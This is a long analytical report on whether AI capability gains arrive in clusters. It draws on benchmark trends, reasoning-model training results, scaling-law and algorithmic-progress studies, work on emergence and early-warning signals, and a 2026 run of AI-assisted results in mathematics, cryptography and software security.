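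The jump would have been hard to recognise at the time. Even with hindsight, the 90% range around the old trend reached 137.7 in mid-September 2024, so o1-mini was still inside it. Only o1, three months later, was clearly outside it. A year after that, Ho and colleagues could still describe the frontier as rising in a straight line. Nobody could have fitted the second line in advance, because there were no reasoning models in mid-2024.

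The arrival of reasoning models is the best-documented candidate for a cluster in AI. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning after pre-training, and models began to write out long chains of reasoning, which used more compute for each answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes, but comparisons of closely related models suggest that their combined effect was large. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model. The one that reasoned at length scored 144.8 on the ECI and the one that answered directly scored 139.0, a gap equal to almost eleven months of progress at the old rate. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base as DeepSeek-V3, came out less than four weeks after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher.

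In both pairs, a change of method raised the average score across many benchmarks without further pre-training, though some skills may not have improved. Epoch AI points out that the companies had targeted mathematics and programming, where automatic rewards work best. If that is why these two skills rose together, the next improvement of this kind would probably improve several other checkable skills at once, such as finding software flaws, but might do little for choosing a research direction.

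### A second speed-up?

The record ECI score stayed close to its faster trend through the first half of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the trend in April, and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June. Fable 5's record then stood for at least two months. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol in July nor Claude Opus 5 later that month beat it. By mid-August the record was 2 points below the trend, though still within the range Epoch AI expected for the next record-holder.

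*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

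Public models' results fit either a faster pace of progress or a single step up, and only the single step would be a small cluster. From October 2025, when GPT-5 Pro held the record, to Fable 5's release the following June, the ECI frontier rose at 18 points a year, compared with 13 over the previous thirteen months. But if the period ends in mid-August, the two months without a new record bring the rate down to 14. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single step up with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. The unreleased models in Anthropic's data are evidence against that reading.

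Another disagreement between measures appeared in early December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, break from their earlier trend, while the ECI and METR's own capability index do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer. If so, improving a base model need not equally improve what it can do after reasoning at length.

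### Which skills sped up together

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but it scales each to match the general index, so they are a poor guide to which skill is advancing fastest. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general score of 160. Such scores can identify models that are unusually good at mathematics, but they don't show whether mathematics as a whole has advanced faster than programming. The mathematics index in the April study has the same limitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on both that index and the ECI, so the two indices had to rise by the same amount between those models. One can still compare whether and when each measure changed pace.

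Time horizons are easier to compare across fields because an hour of human work is the same unit in each. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every 3.6 months in two fields, but one field's horizon is a hundred times shorter, that field reaches any given length two years after the other, even if both sped up in the same month.

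Progress is hardest to assess on tasks that call for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives some of the results. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR graded the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

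Models' judgment lags but is improving, and nobody has graded it for long enough to tell whether that improvement sped up in 2024. Matt Putz of METR expects such trends to remain difficult to establish, partly because an expert has to read every answer. That requirement also makes it hard for developers to train models on these tasks with automatic rewards. The skills most likely to have missed the speed-up therefore have the worst data.

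*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons implied by benchmark trends, at an 80% success rate, with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own research work. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, this gap corresponds to a delay of 18 or 19 months. A large gap is not surprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

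That estimate assumes AI is improving as fast at real work as it is on benchmarks. Naam found that the horizon on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted, so the delay would be longer than estimated and still growing. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a growth rate, but if the finding holds up, we would have more warning before AI can do a researcher's whole job than the benchmark trend suggests.

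Reasoning models usually write out their steps, and for years models could do little without them. Their ability to reason without written steps then jumped, on a different schedule from their other skills. Based on models released between 2019 and April 2026, researchers had expected the time horizon for unwritten reasoning to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. UK AISI's estimate, from mathematics alone, was 30 minutes.

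Astra improved at abstract puzzles, chains of look-ups, questions about cause and effect, and keeping track of what another person believes. These seemingly separate skills all require several steps in sequence, so an improvement in that one ability could have raised them all in the same model. Astra's gains are a second, smaller example of the pattern from 2024. The estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour.

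### Could the measurements have produced the speed-up?

Companies now release models more often, and that alone can make progress look faster. Epoch AI counts 13 record-setting reasoning models in 21 months, against 10 non-reasoning ones in about two years. Suppose companies improve their best internal model by 1 point a month throughout, but switch from releasing every six months to releasing every month. The best public model would go from an average of 3 points behind the internal one to half a point behind. Outsiders would see 2.5 points of extra progress, even though internal progress had not sped up.

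More frequent model releases could make the frontier seem to jump once, but they couldn't make it climb faster for almost two years. Epoch AI also accounted for them by drawing a straight line between each record and the next, so that extra releases in between added nothing, and got the same overall result.

The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and many since 2024 test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which reasoning models do best. As these benchmarks make up more of the index, reasoning models will appear to improve faster overall than they do at most tasks. METR's suite might have a similar flaw because it combines very short software tasks with much longer ones. Small gains in reliability matter most on long tasks, as in the earlier twenty-step example, so steady progress could appear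 to speed up once models master the short tasks and move on to the long ones.

WeirdML V2, a single benchmark over the whole period, showed no speed-up. This would be expected if the changing mix of benchmarks had produced the speed-up elsewhere, but equally if training had not focused on problems like WeirdML's.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed the 30-minute mark at about the time reasoning models arrived. After that, each doubling took more improvement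 than before, yet the doublings came faster, so the time horizon may well understate the speed-up.

The ECI has no such check on its units. Lewis's objection, that no capability scale has equal units, applies to the comparison of 6 points a year with 14. If a point above 137 represented less than half as much improvement as a point below it, progress would not have sped up. The scores can't rule this out, because the size of a point depends on the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose mainly for its simplicity.

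But stretching or squeezing a scale can't change the order of the models on it, though using a different mix of benchmarks might. By Epoch AI's central estimates, no non-reasoning model matched o1-mini until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later, and GPT-4.5 was still behind o1, which by then had been out for more than two months. The evidence for a jump in late 2024 is therefore stronger than the evidence that progress has been two to three times as fast ever since.

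## What training runs show about compute, data and methods as common causes

Companies usually change compute, data and training methods together, so the scores of finished models can't show which of these put o1-mini ahead of its trend. To find out, researchers need to change one input and hold the others constant, which hardly anyone outside the leading companies can afford to do with a large model. The best evidence therefore comes from small models, from families of models that differ mainly in size, and from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published its model's scores from each stage of training.

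### More compute raises nearly every skill

A family such as Meta's Llama 2 contains models of several sizes that the developer trained in much the same way, so compute is the main difference between them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models from 21 families. Their tests covered general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, school mathematics, programming and several languages. In simplified form, their scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the size of the training run, has two steps:

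capability = efficiency × log(compute) + starting level

score = σ(weight × capability + constant)

The efficiency and starting level depend on the family, and the weight and constant depend on the test. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. Suppose a family gains 1 unit of capability from each tenfold increase in compute, and its scores are σ(2 × (capability − 3)) in coding and σ(capability − 4) in science. A model with a capability of 3 scores 50% in coding and 27% in science. With ten times the compute, it scores 88% and 50%. A family that starts half a unit behind needs about 3.2 times as much compute to match these scores, but its scores rise in the same pattern.

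Real models followed this pattern closely. A single component, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and three components together accounted for about 97%. Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The formula, fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, also predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks.

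Little besides size and compute changes within a model family, so comparing its models is close to an experiment and gives good evidence that compute causes joint gains. But most families have only three to five sizes, and a straight line easily fits so few points. Kearns also objects that the leading component is mostly a stand-in for model size, so it shouldn't count as a separate general ability. Kearns's own model, which lets size affect several capabilities separately, predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately.

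A later test shows where compute is no longer a sufficient explanation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

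The boundary hardly moved on four benchmarks, which covered mixed reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science, professional knowledge and reasoning about stories. The share of newer models above it stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%, though this is a loose standard, since the share could double and still meet it. In competition mathematics, newer models kept beating the old boundary. Instruction following also improved at first, but by less.

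More compute therefore went with better scores on all six benchmarks, while the improvements developers made at a given level of compute helped mainly with mathematics. Post-training also helped some abilities more than others. Models that had only been pre-trained were already near the boundary on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and instruction following.

Smooth growth in compute doesn't by itself make capabilities cluster. Bengio and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a skill that needs ten times as much compute as another would arrive about 17 months later.

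American export controls on advanced chips are a rough natural experiment, because they reduce Chinese developers' compute without directly changing their methods. Chinese companies have weakened the effect by using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

If Chinese models fall behind, a chip shortage will be only one possible cause. The findings of Zhang and colleagues suggest a way to check whether it is the main one. If it is, the gap should widen more in knowledge and science than in mathematics, where performance has kept improving without extra compute.

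### A few changes of method account for most of the gain

Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Ho and others estimated in 2024 that such improvements had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible.

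Researchers removed one improvement at a time, such as a better way of representing word order, from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same level of error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate effects gives 21.7, so the effects partly overlapped.

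The results looked very different when Gundlach and colleagues varied the size of the training run. A transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM to reach a poor level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. Extending these curves to the compute that developers were using in 2023 gives the following estimates:

| Change | Compute saved (factor) | Share of the gain |
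|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated on the logarithm of the total because the savings multiply. By this measure, two changes account for 88% of the gain. The exact numbers are uncertain because the largest transformer tested had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model. The total is also lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small improvements might explain the difference.

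If big changes of method are rare and affect everything a model does, they are a shared input that could produce a cluster of advances. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in methods is less smooth than the usual trend lines imply. But the benefits of a single large discovery can still arrive slowly. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and kept growing as developers trained larger models. This advantage would also have looked modest in a small experiment, which makes the next such discovery hard to recognise early.

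*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of the methods, but quality counts only up to the level of compute. With compute at 10, improving the methods from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving them further to 20 adds nothing. If compute then doubles to 20, capability jumps to 400. Dafoe would call the unused methods an overhang. In such a world, AI that automates AI research might produce many good ideas that would not improve its abilities until more chips became available.

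Estimates of how fast methods improve each year depend on the comparison used. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can seem to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with the LSTM but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found a two- to sixfold gain a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its much higher figure on how much less compute later models need to match an earlier score. Some of that reduction may come from distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts distillation as an improvement in data rather than in efficiency.

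### Reasoning training lifted some skills much more than others

Gundlach and colleagues' study stops in 2023, before the change of method that matters most for clustering in recent years. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1, which reasons at length before answering, with GPT-4o, which does not. On a competition mathematics exam, o1 scored 74%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. In programming contests, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o. Scores on graduate-level questions rose from 60% to 93% in physics and from 40% to 65% in chemistry, but only from 62% to 69% in biology. Human graders did not prefer an early version of o1 on some language tasks.

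OpenAI achieved this without much more training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. Matching their mathematics and science scores by pre-training alone would have taken roughly ten times as much compute. That estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from no gain to a hundredfold. Results from two Claude models suggest that about half the gain came from the training and half from the extra compute the models use while answering.

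Epoch AI also found that reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of its benchmarks and gained more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. They were hardly better at creative writing or at guessing a photo's location. The share of real tasks that did not benefit is probably higher than 10%, because benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check.

DeepSeek provides more direct evidence, because it changed the training of one model in stages. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with a pre-trained model and rewarded it for correct final answers, without showing it how to reason. The model's score on a mathematics exam rose from 16% to 78%. It also did very well in coding contests and in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry.

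This model, R1-Zero, produced output that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the released version, R1, in more stages, starting with a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning. The table shows how many points each later stage added.

| Test | Reasoning training | Added general and software data | Final training on reasoning and helpfulness |
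|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | +15.0 | +4.1 | +1.7 |
| Coding contests | +6.0 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Graduate-level science | +4.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Editing code in several languages | +18.9 | +19.2 | +8.5 |
| Following instructions | +0.3 | +6.1 | +5.2 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | +5.7 | +6.3 | +25.5 |
| Chat quality (Arena-Hard) | −3.8 | +2.4 | +16.7 |

Scores in mathematics, coding and science rose together when the training rewarded reasoning, while instruction following barely changed and the two chat tests gave conflicting results. The last stage mostly reversed this pattern. A single training method can therefore cause a cluster of advances, but only in the skills it rewards and some closely related ones. This fits the 2024 speed-up, which Epoch AI could establish only in mathematics and programming.

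The first column somewhat exaggerates the effect of reasoning training. The conversational examples had lowered the mathematics score from R1-Zero's 78% to 59%, so reasoning training partly restored what the model had lost. The table also covers only one order of stages, and the same training might have added more or less in a different order.

### Rivals caught up within four months

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024 but kept its raw reasoning hidden, partly to protect its competitive advantage. On 20 November, 69 days later, DeepSeek (2024) announced a preview model that it said matched the early o1 on two mathematics benchmarks. Alibaba released a reasoning model, QwQ, the same month. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a guide to reproducing o1, had appeared by December.

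Google followed on 19 December with a model for problems in programming, physics and mathematics, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model* (2024). Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 ‘reasoning’ AI model* that it used techniques OpenAI had pioneered with o1. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek (2025) released R1, reported that it performed about as well as the full o1, and let anyone download the weights.

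A commenter on *New o1-like model QwQ beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only 32B* doubted that these models were really alike, pointing out that neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had shown its model improving with more training. The commenter suggested that the training might only have made the models do reliably what they could already do sometimes. Guo and colleagues later answered the first point by publishing results that showed R1-Zero improving steadily over the whole training run. They largely agreed with the second, concluding that pre-trained models already had substantial potential for complex reasoning.

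If they are right, several companies had strong pre-trained models whose abilities they couldn't fully use, and reasoning training made those abilities usable at every company that adopted it. This would explain why rivals caught up so fast, including one with restricted access to chips. The same method would also have produced two kinds of cluster, since several skills improved in each model and several developers gained those skills within months.

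The first copies seem to have been narrower than their mathematics scores suggested. In informal tests reported in *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a user found DeepSeek's preview as good as the early o1 at school competition mathematics, but worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. Anyone planning for a capability to spread would have had about ten weeks before a rival matched OpenAI in mathematics, and probably longer for skills that the new method didn't reward.

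### What extra data improves

The middle column of DeepSeek's table is the closest thing here to an experiment on data. DeepSeek added a large amount of general writing and software-engineering data, along with more reasoning examples. The model improved by 19 points at editing existing code, but by only 1 point in coding contests and half a point in science. The added data greatly improved one programming skill but did little for another.

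Broader training produced a model that people preferred to talk to, but it lowered performance on some hard problems. The finished R1 scored 71.5% in graduate-level science, compared with 75.8% for R1-Zero, and 79% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 88%.

The evidence that training on code improves other skills is fairly weak. Ruan and colleagues found that the overall capability of StarCoder, a model family trained specifically on code, rose with compute much as other families' did. But that measure includes programming, so it could rise without much improvement in other skills. OpenAI gave a version of o1 further training in programming, which raised it from the 89th to the 93rd percentile in coding contests, but its announcement doesn't give that version's scores in other subjects. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers to several kinds of problem in the same run, so its results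 can't separate the effect of training on mathematics from that of training on code.

Training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs can give it a whole group of skills at once. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on R1's outputs and reported that the two largest matched o1-mini. Guo and colleagues found that the small models reasoned better than the versions their original developers had tuned to follow instructions. A developer who distils a model in this way doesn't have to discover how to produce each skill, so a cluster of advances at one company can soon appear at others.

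Distillation also complicates the comparison between DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning training, so the 6.6-point gap between the two models on the ECI probably understates the full effect of that training.

### Scoring can make smooth progress look sudden

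So far the gains have mostly grown smoothly with compute or training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) drew attention to abilities that seemed to be exceptions. It called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. If many abilities worked like this, a slightly larger model might gain several of them without warning.

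Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a calculation has a ten-digit answer, the model has the same chance of getting each digit right, and every tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per digit.

| Compute | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
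| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 100 | 82.5% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 64% |

The last column is the middle one raised to the tenth power. If a researcher asked 50 questions and gave credit only for whole answers, there would be about an even chance that the two smallest models both scored zero. The third would then seem to have learned arithmetic suddenly. Counting correct digits would have shown rapid progress from the start.

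Ruan and colleagues compared many models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve. They could predict this curve using only models weaker than the smallest Llama 2.

A better scoring rule gives more warning but doesn't remove the threshold. As in the earlier twenty-step example, some tasks fail if any one part goes wrong, so a model's usefulness can rise from almost nothing to a great deal over a fairly narrow range of compute. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that such gains are unpredictable than against the claim that they are sudden for the people affected.

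### A copying skill that did appear suddenly

All-or-nothing scoring can't explain every jump. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied a simple skill called induction, in which a model predicts the rest of a repeated random sequence by copying from its first appearance. Howe measured the skill on a continuous scale, as how much better the model predicts the second copy than the first.

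The models were five versions of Pythia, a set of small open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. After about 1.07 billion tokens, having seen the sequence before raised the probability that a model assigned to the correct next token by about 2%. At the next saved copy, after about 2.1 billion tokens, it raised that probability by a factor of roughly 16,000. All five versions showed this increase between the same two saved copies.

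An internal change came before the ability to copy. To copy a sequence, the network needs a part that attends to the previous token, so that it can learn which token followed which. At 1.07 billion tokens, Howe's measure of this part was already about ten times its starting level, although the models could barely copy. Howe found the same order in two generations of OLMo, another family of open models.

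The shared date is less significant than it seems. The five versions used the same batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its weights) and the same context length (the amount of text it can take into account at once). Earlier work had found that these settings largely determine when induction appears. Training also doubled in length between the two saved copies, so the versions may have acquired the skill at somewhat different times. And the comparison covers only one skill, so it doesn't show whether several skills would appear together in one model, which is the kind of cluster that worries governments.

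To test whether the internal change could serve as a warning, Howe trained 30 tiny transformers that differed only in their random starting points. They learned to copy after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The internal change came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the training needed to learn copying. The order in which the models showed the change almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned to copy. The models' overall error predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead.

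The warning signal could also give false alarms. Howe built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for reasons other than copying, then trained ten models that could not learn to copy. The signal appeared in all ten. Requiring early signs of copying behaviour as well as the internal change removed these false alarms, and the combined signal still appeared well before the copying skill did.

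A fixed number of steps turned out to be a poor guide to the delay, because halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the weights, more than doubled it. A proportion worked better. Across 80 runs, the signal typically appeared after 84% of the training needed for the skill:

step when copying appears ≈ 1.19 × step when the signal appears

A signal at step 5,000 would predict copying at about step 5,950. Howe set a range around this rule in advance and tested it at a new learning rate, where copying fell within the range in all five runs.

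Much of this doesn't carry over to frontier models. Researchers know which internal part of a model forms before the model can copy, but Howe acknowledges that they don't know the equivalent for most worrying capabilities. Nobody has shown that planning a cyberattack or designing an experiment has one clear precursor. These skills probably combine many abilities, some of which may improve gradually.

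A frontier developer also can't repeat a training run 30 times to calibrate an alarm, and would struggle to make comparison models that are certain never to gain the skill. Each new training recipe might change the timing again. Howe suggests training models with the relevant data removed, which a large company could do on a smaller scale. But a skill that draws on general reading and reasoning would be hard to remove this way.

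Even if the rule held for a frontier model, the notice would be short. If a dangerous skill appeared on day 60 of a training run, the signal would come around day 51. Nine days might be enough to pause the run and test the model, but not to repair the systems it could attack.

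## Whether the breakthroughs of 2026 form a cluster

DeepSeek's training runs improved several checkable skills at once, and something similar seemed to happen on a larger scale in 2026. Within a few months, people using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, broke factoring records, deciphered centuries-old ciphers and found an unusual number of software flaws. Whether these results form a cluster depends on which models and methods produced them, and on which other abilities did not improve at the same time.

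### Fourteen results in seven months

In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) dates the start of the run in mathematics to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The table starts with that result and gives the date each one became public.

| Date | Result | AI used, and when it appeared |
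|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture | An OpenAI language model |
| June | About 1,500 serious software flaws at 21 organisations | Claude Mythos Preview (April), at least in part |
| 28 July | Weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and in a reduced version of the AES cipher | Claude Mythos Preview (April) |
| 10 August | Progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis | An unreleased Claude |
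| 3 September | Factoring of an 862-bit RSA number | Cognition's coding agent, Devin |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes breakdown with an outside force | An unreleased OpenAI model, in training from 28 August |
| Mid-September on | Dozens of historical ciphers | Several models, including GPT-6 Astra (about September) |
| 19 September | Factoring of an 896-bit RSA number | Claude |
| 6 October | Results on 372 open problems in mathematics | The same unreleased OpenAI model |
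| October | 49 of 50 research calculations in physics | GPT-6 Astra (about September) |
| 20 November | Incomplete proof of Navier–Stokes breakdown without an outside force | Heavy AI assistance |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Claude, over months of work |
| 23 November | Linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees | GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-November) |
| 30 November | A theoretical attack on new encryption standards | Unreleased Anthropic models |

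The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians wondered whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof that this can happen without an outside force. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao described their proof as readable but incomplete.

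The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that determines how regularly prime numbers occur. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

An RSA number is the product of two large primes, and the difficulty of finding those primes protects much of the internet's traffic. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *Mixed feelings* (AFP, 2026) describes the ciphers. The physics result comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026), which used unpublished calculations that would typically take a world expert about a day or less.

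A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects a whole network with the lowest total weight (for example, length). *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) showed how to find one in time proportional to the number of links. The previous record, from 2000, was slower by a factor that stays tiny for any network that could exist, so the advance matters mainly to theorists.

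### The dates alone do not show a cluster

From May to November, the table has 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 2 and 4 results a month. The mean and sample variance are both 2, and in a Poisson process the two are equal on average. Counting from January adds four empty months and raises the variance to about 1.7 times the mean, but random arrivals would vary that much nearly one time in ten. What counts as one result matters far more than the starting month. If each problem in OpenAI's October release counted separately, that month would have hundreds of results and any test would find a cluster.

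Counting these results can't settle whether they form a cluster, since each was listed only because it succeeded and attracted notice. Such a list can't show how often models failed, whether abilities that drew less attention improved just as much, or whether the same search would have found an equally impressive list in another year. To answer those questions, someone would have had to choose the tasks in January, including some that looked hopeless, and record what happened to each.

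Some projects do report how many problems they tried. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who gave 67 problems to an AI system called AlphaEvolve. It improved slightly on the best known answer to 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems for its October release. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or about 6% of those it tried.

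With so many attempts, even a model that usually fails can produce many results. A model that solves one open problem in a thousand would solve about four of the 4,000, and one that solves 6% would solve 240. An evaluator who had tested each model on ten such problems would probably have seen no successes from the weaker model and perhaps one from the stronger.

### Half the results trace to three models

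The results in the table look more like a cluster when grouped by model. Half of them came wholly or partly from Claude Mythos Preview, the GPT-6 Astra family, or the unreleased OpenAI model behind the September Navier–Stokes proof.

OpenAI began training that unreleased model on 28 August and within days described its performance as a “step change”. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to the same model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The problems came from most broad areas of mathematics, so a common ability explains the results much better than hundreds of separate advances would.

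However, all of these results depend on one capability, proving theorems. Governments are more worried about one model gaining several different capabilities, and GPT-6 Astra is a better candidate for that. People used it to read ciphers and do physics calculations, and on 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

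Algorithm design improved as well. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated their main ideas “with minimal human intellectual intervention”, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), another November paper on spanning trees, presents ideas developed in discussions with the original GPT-6 Astra.

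These examples show that related models had several abilities within a few months, but not that the abilities arrived together. To find out, researchers would need to give OpenAI's earlier models the same ciphers, physics calculations and algorithm problems. If those models failed at everything and Astra succeeded, the abilities arrived together with Astra. If the earlier models could already do half of the physics, that skill had been improving for longer and people noticed it late.

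OpenAI hasn't explained what made its unreleased model so much better. If the cause was a new training method, it would be a shared input of the kind that produced the first reasoning models. A larger training run could have had a similar effect.

Progress on the Riemann hypothesis came in several steps, which people outside the AI companies could follow. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that an unreleased Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, OpenAI's model ruled out the outer quarter of the region where these zeros could lie. The full proof came 102 days after Anthropic's post.

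Even specialists would have had trouble predicting from these steps when the proof would come. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the result proved in October an intermediate one that “no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH”. Mathematicians had also been making partial progress for decades without coming close to a full proof.

### More attempts, and announcements that bunched

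Some results came close together because one attempt prompted another. OpenAI's researchers turned to the Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, after hearing a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of them. OpenAI later learned that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had by then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The timing of the two Navier–Stokes efforts was therefore linked, however the dispute over credit is resolved.

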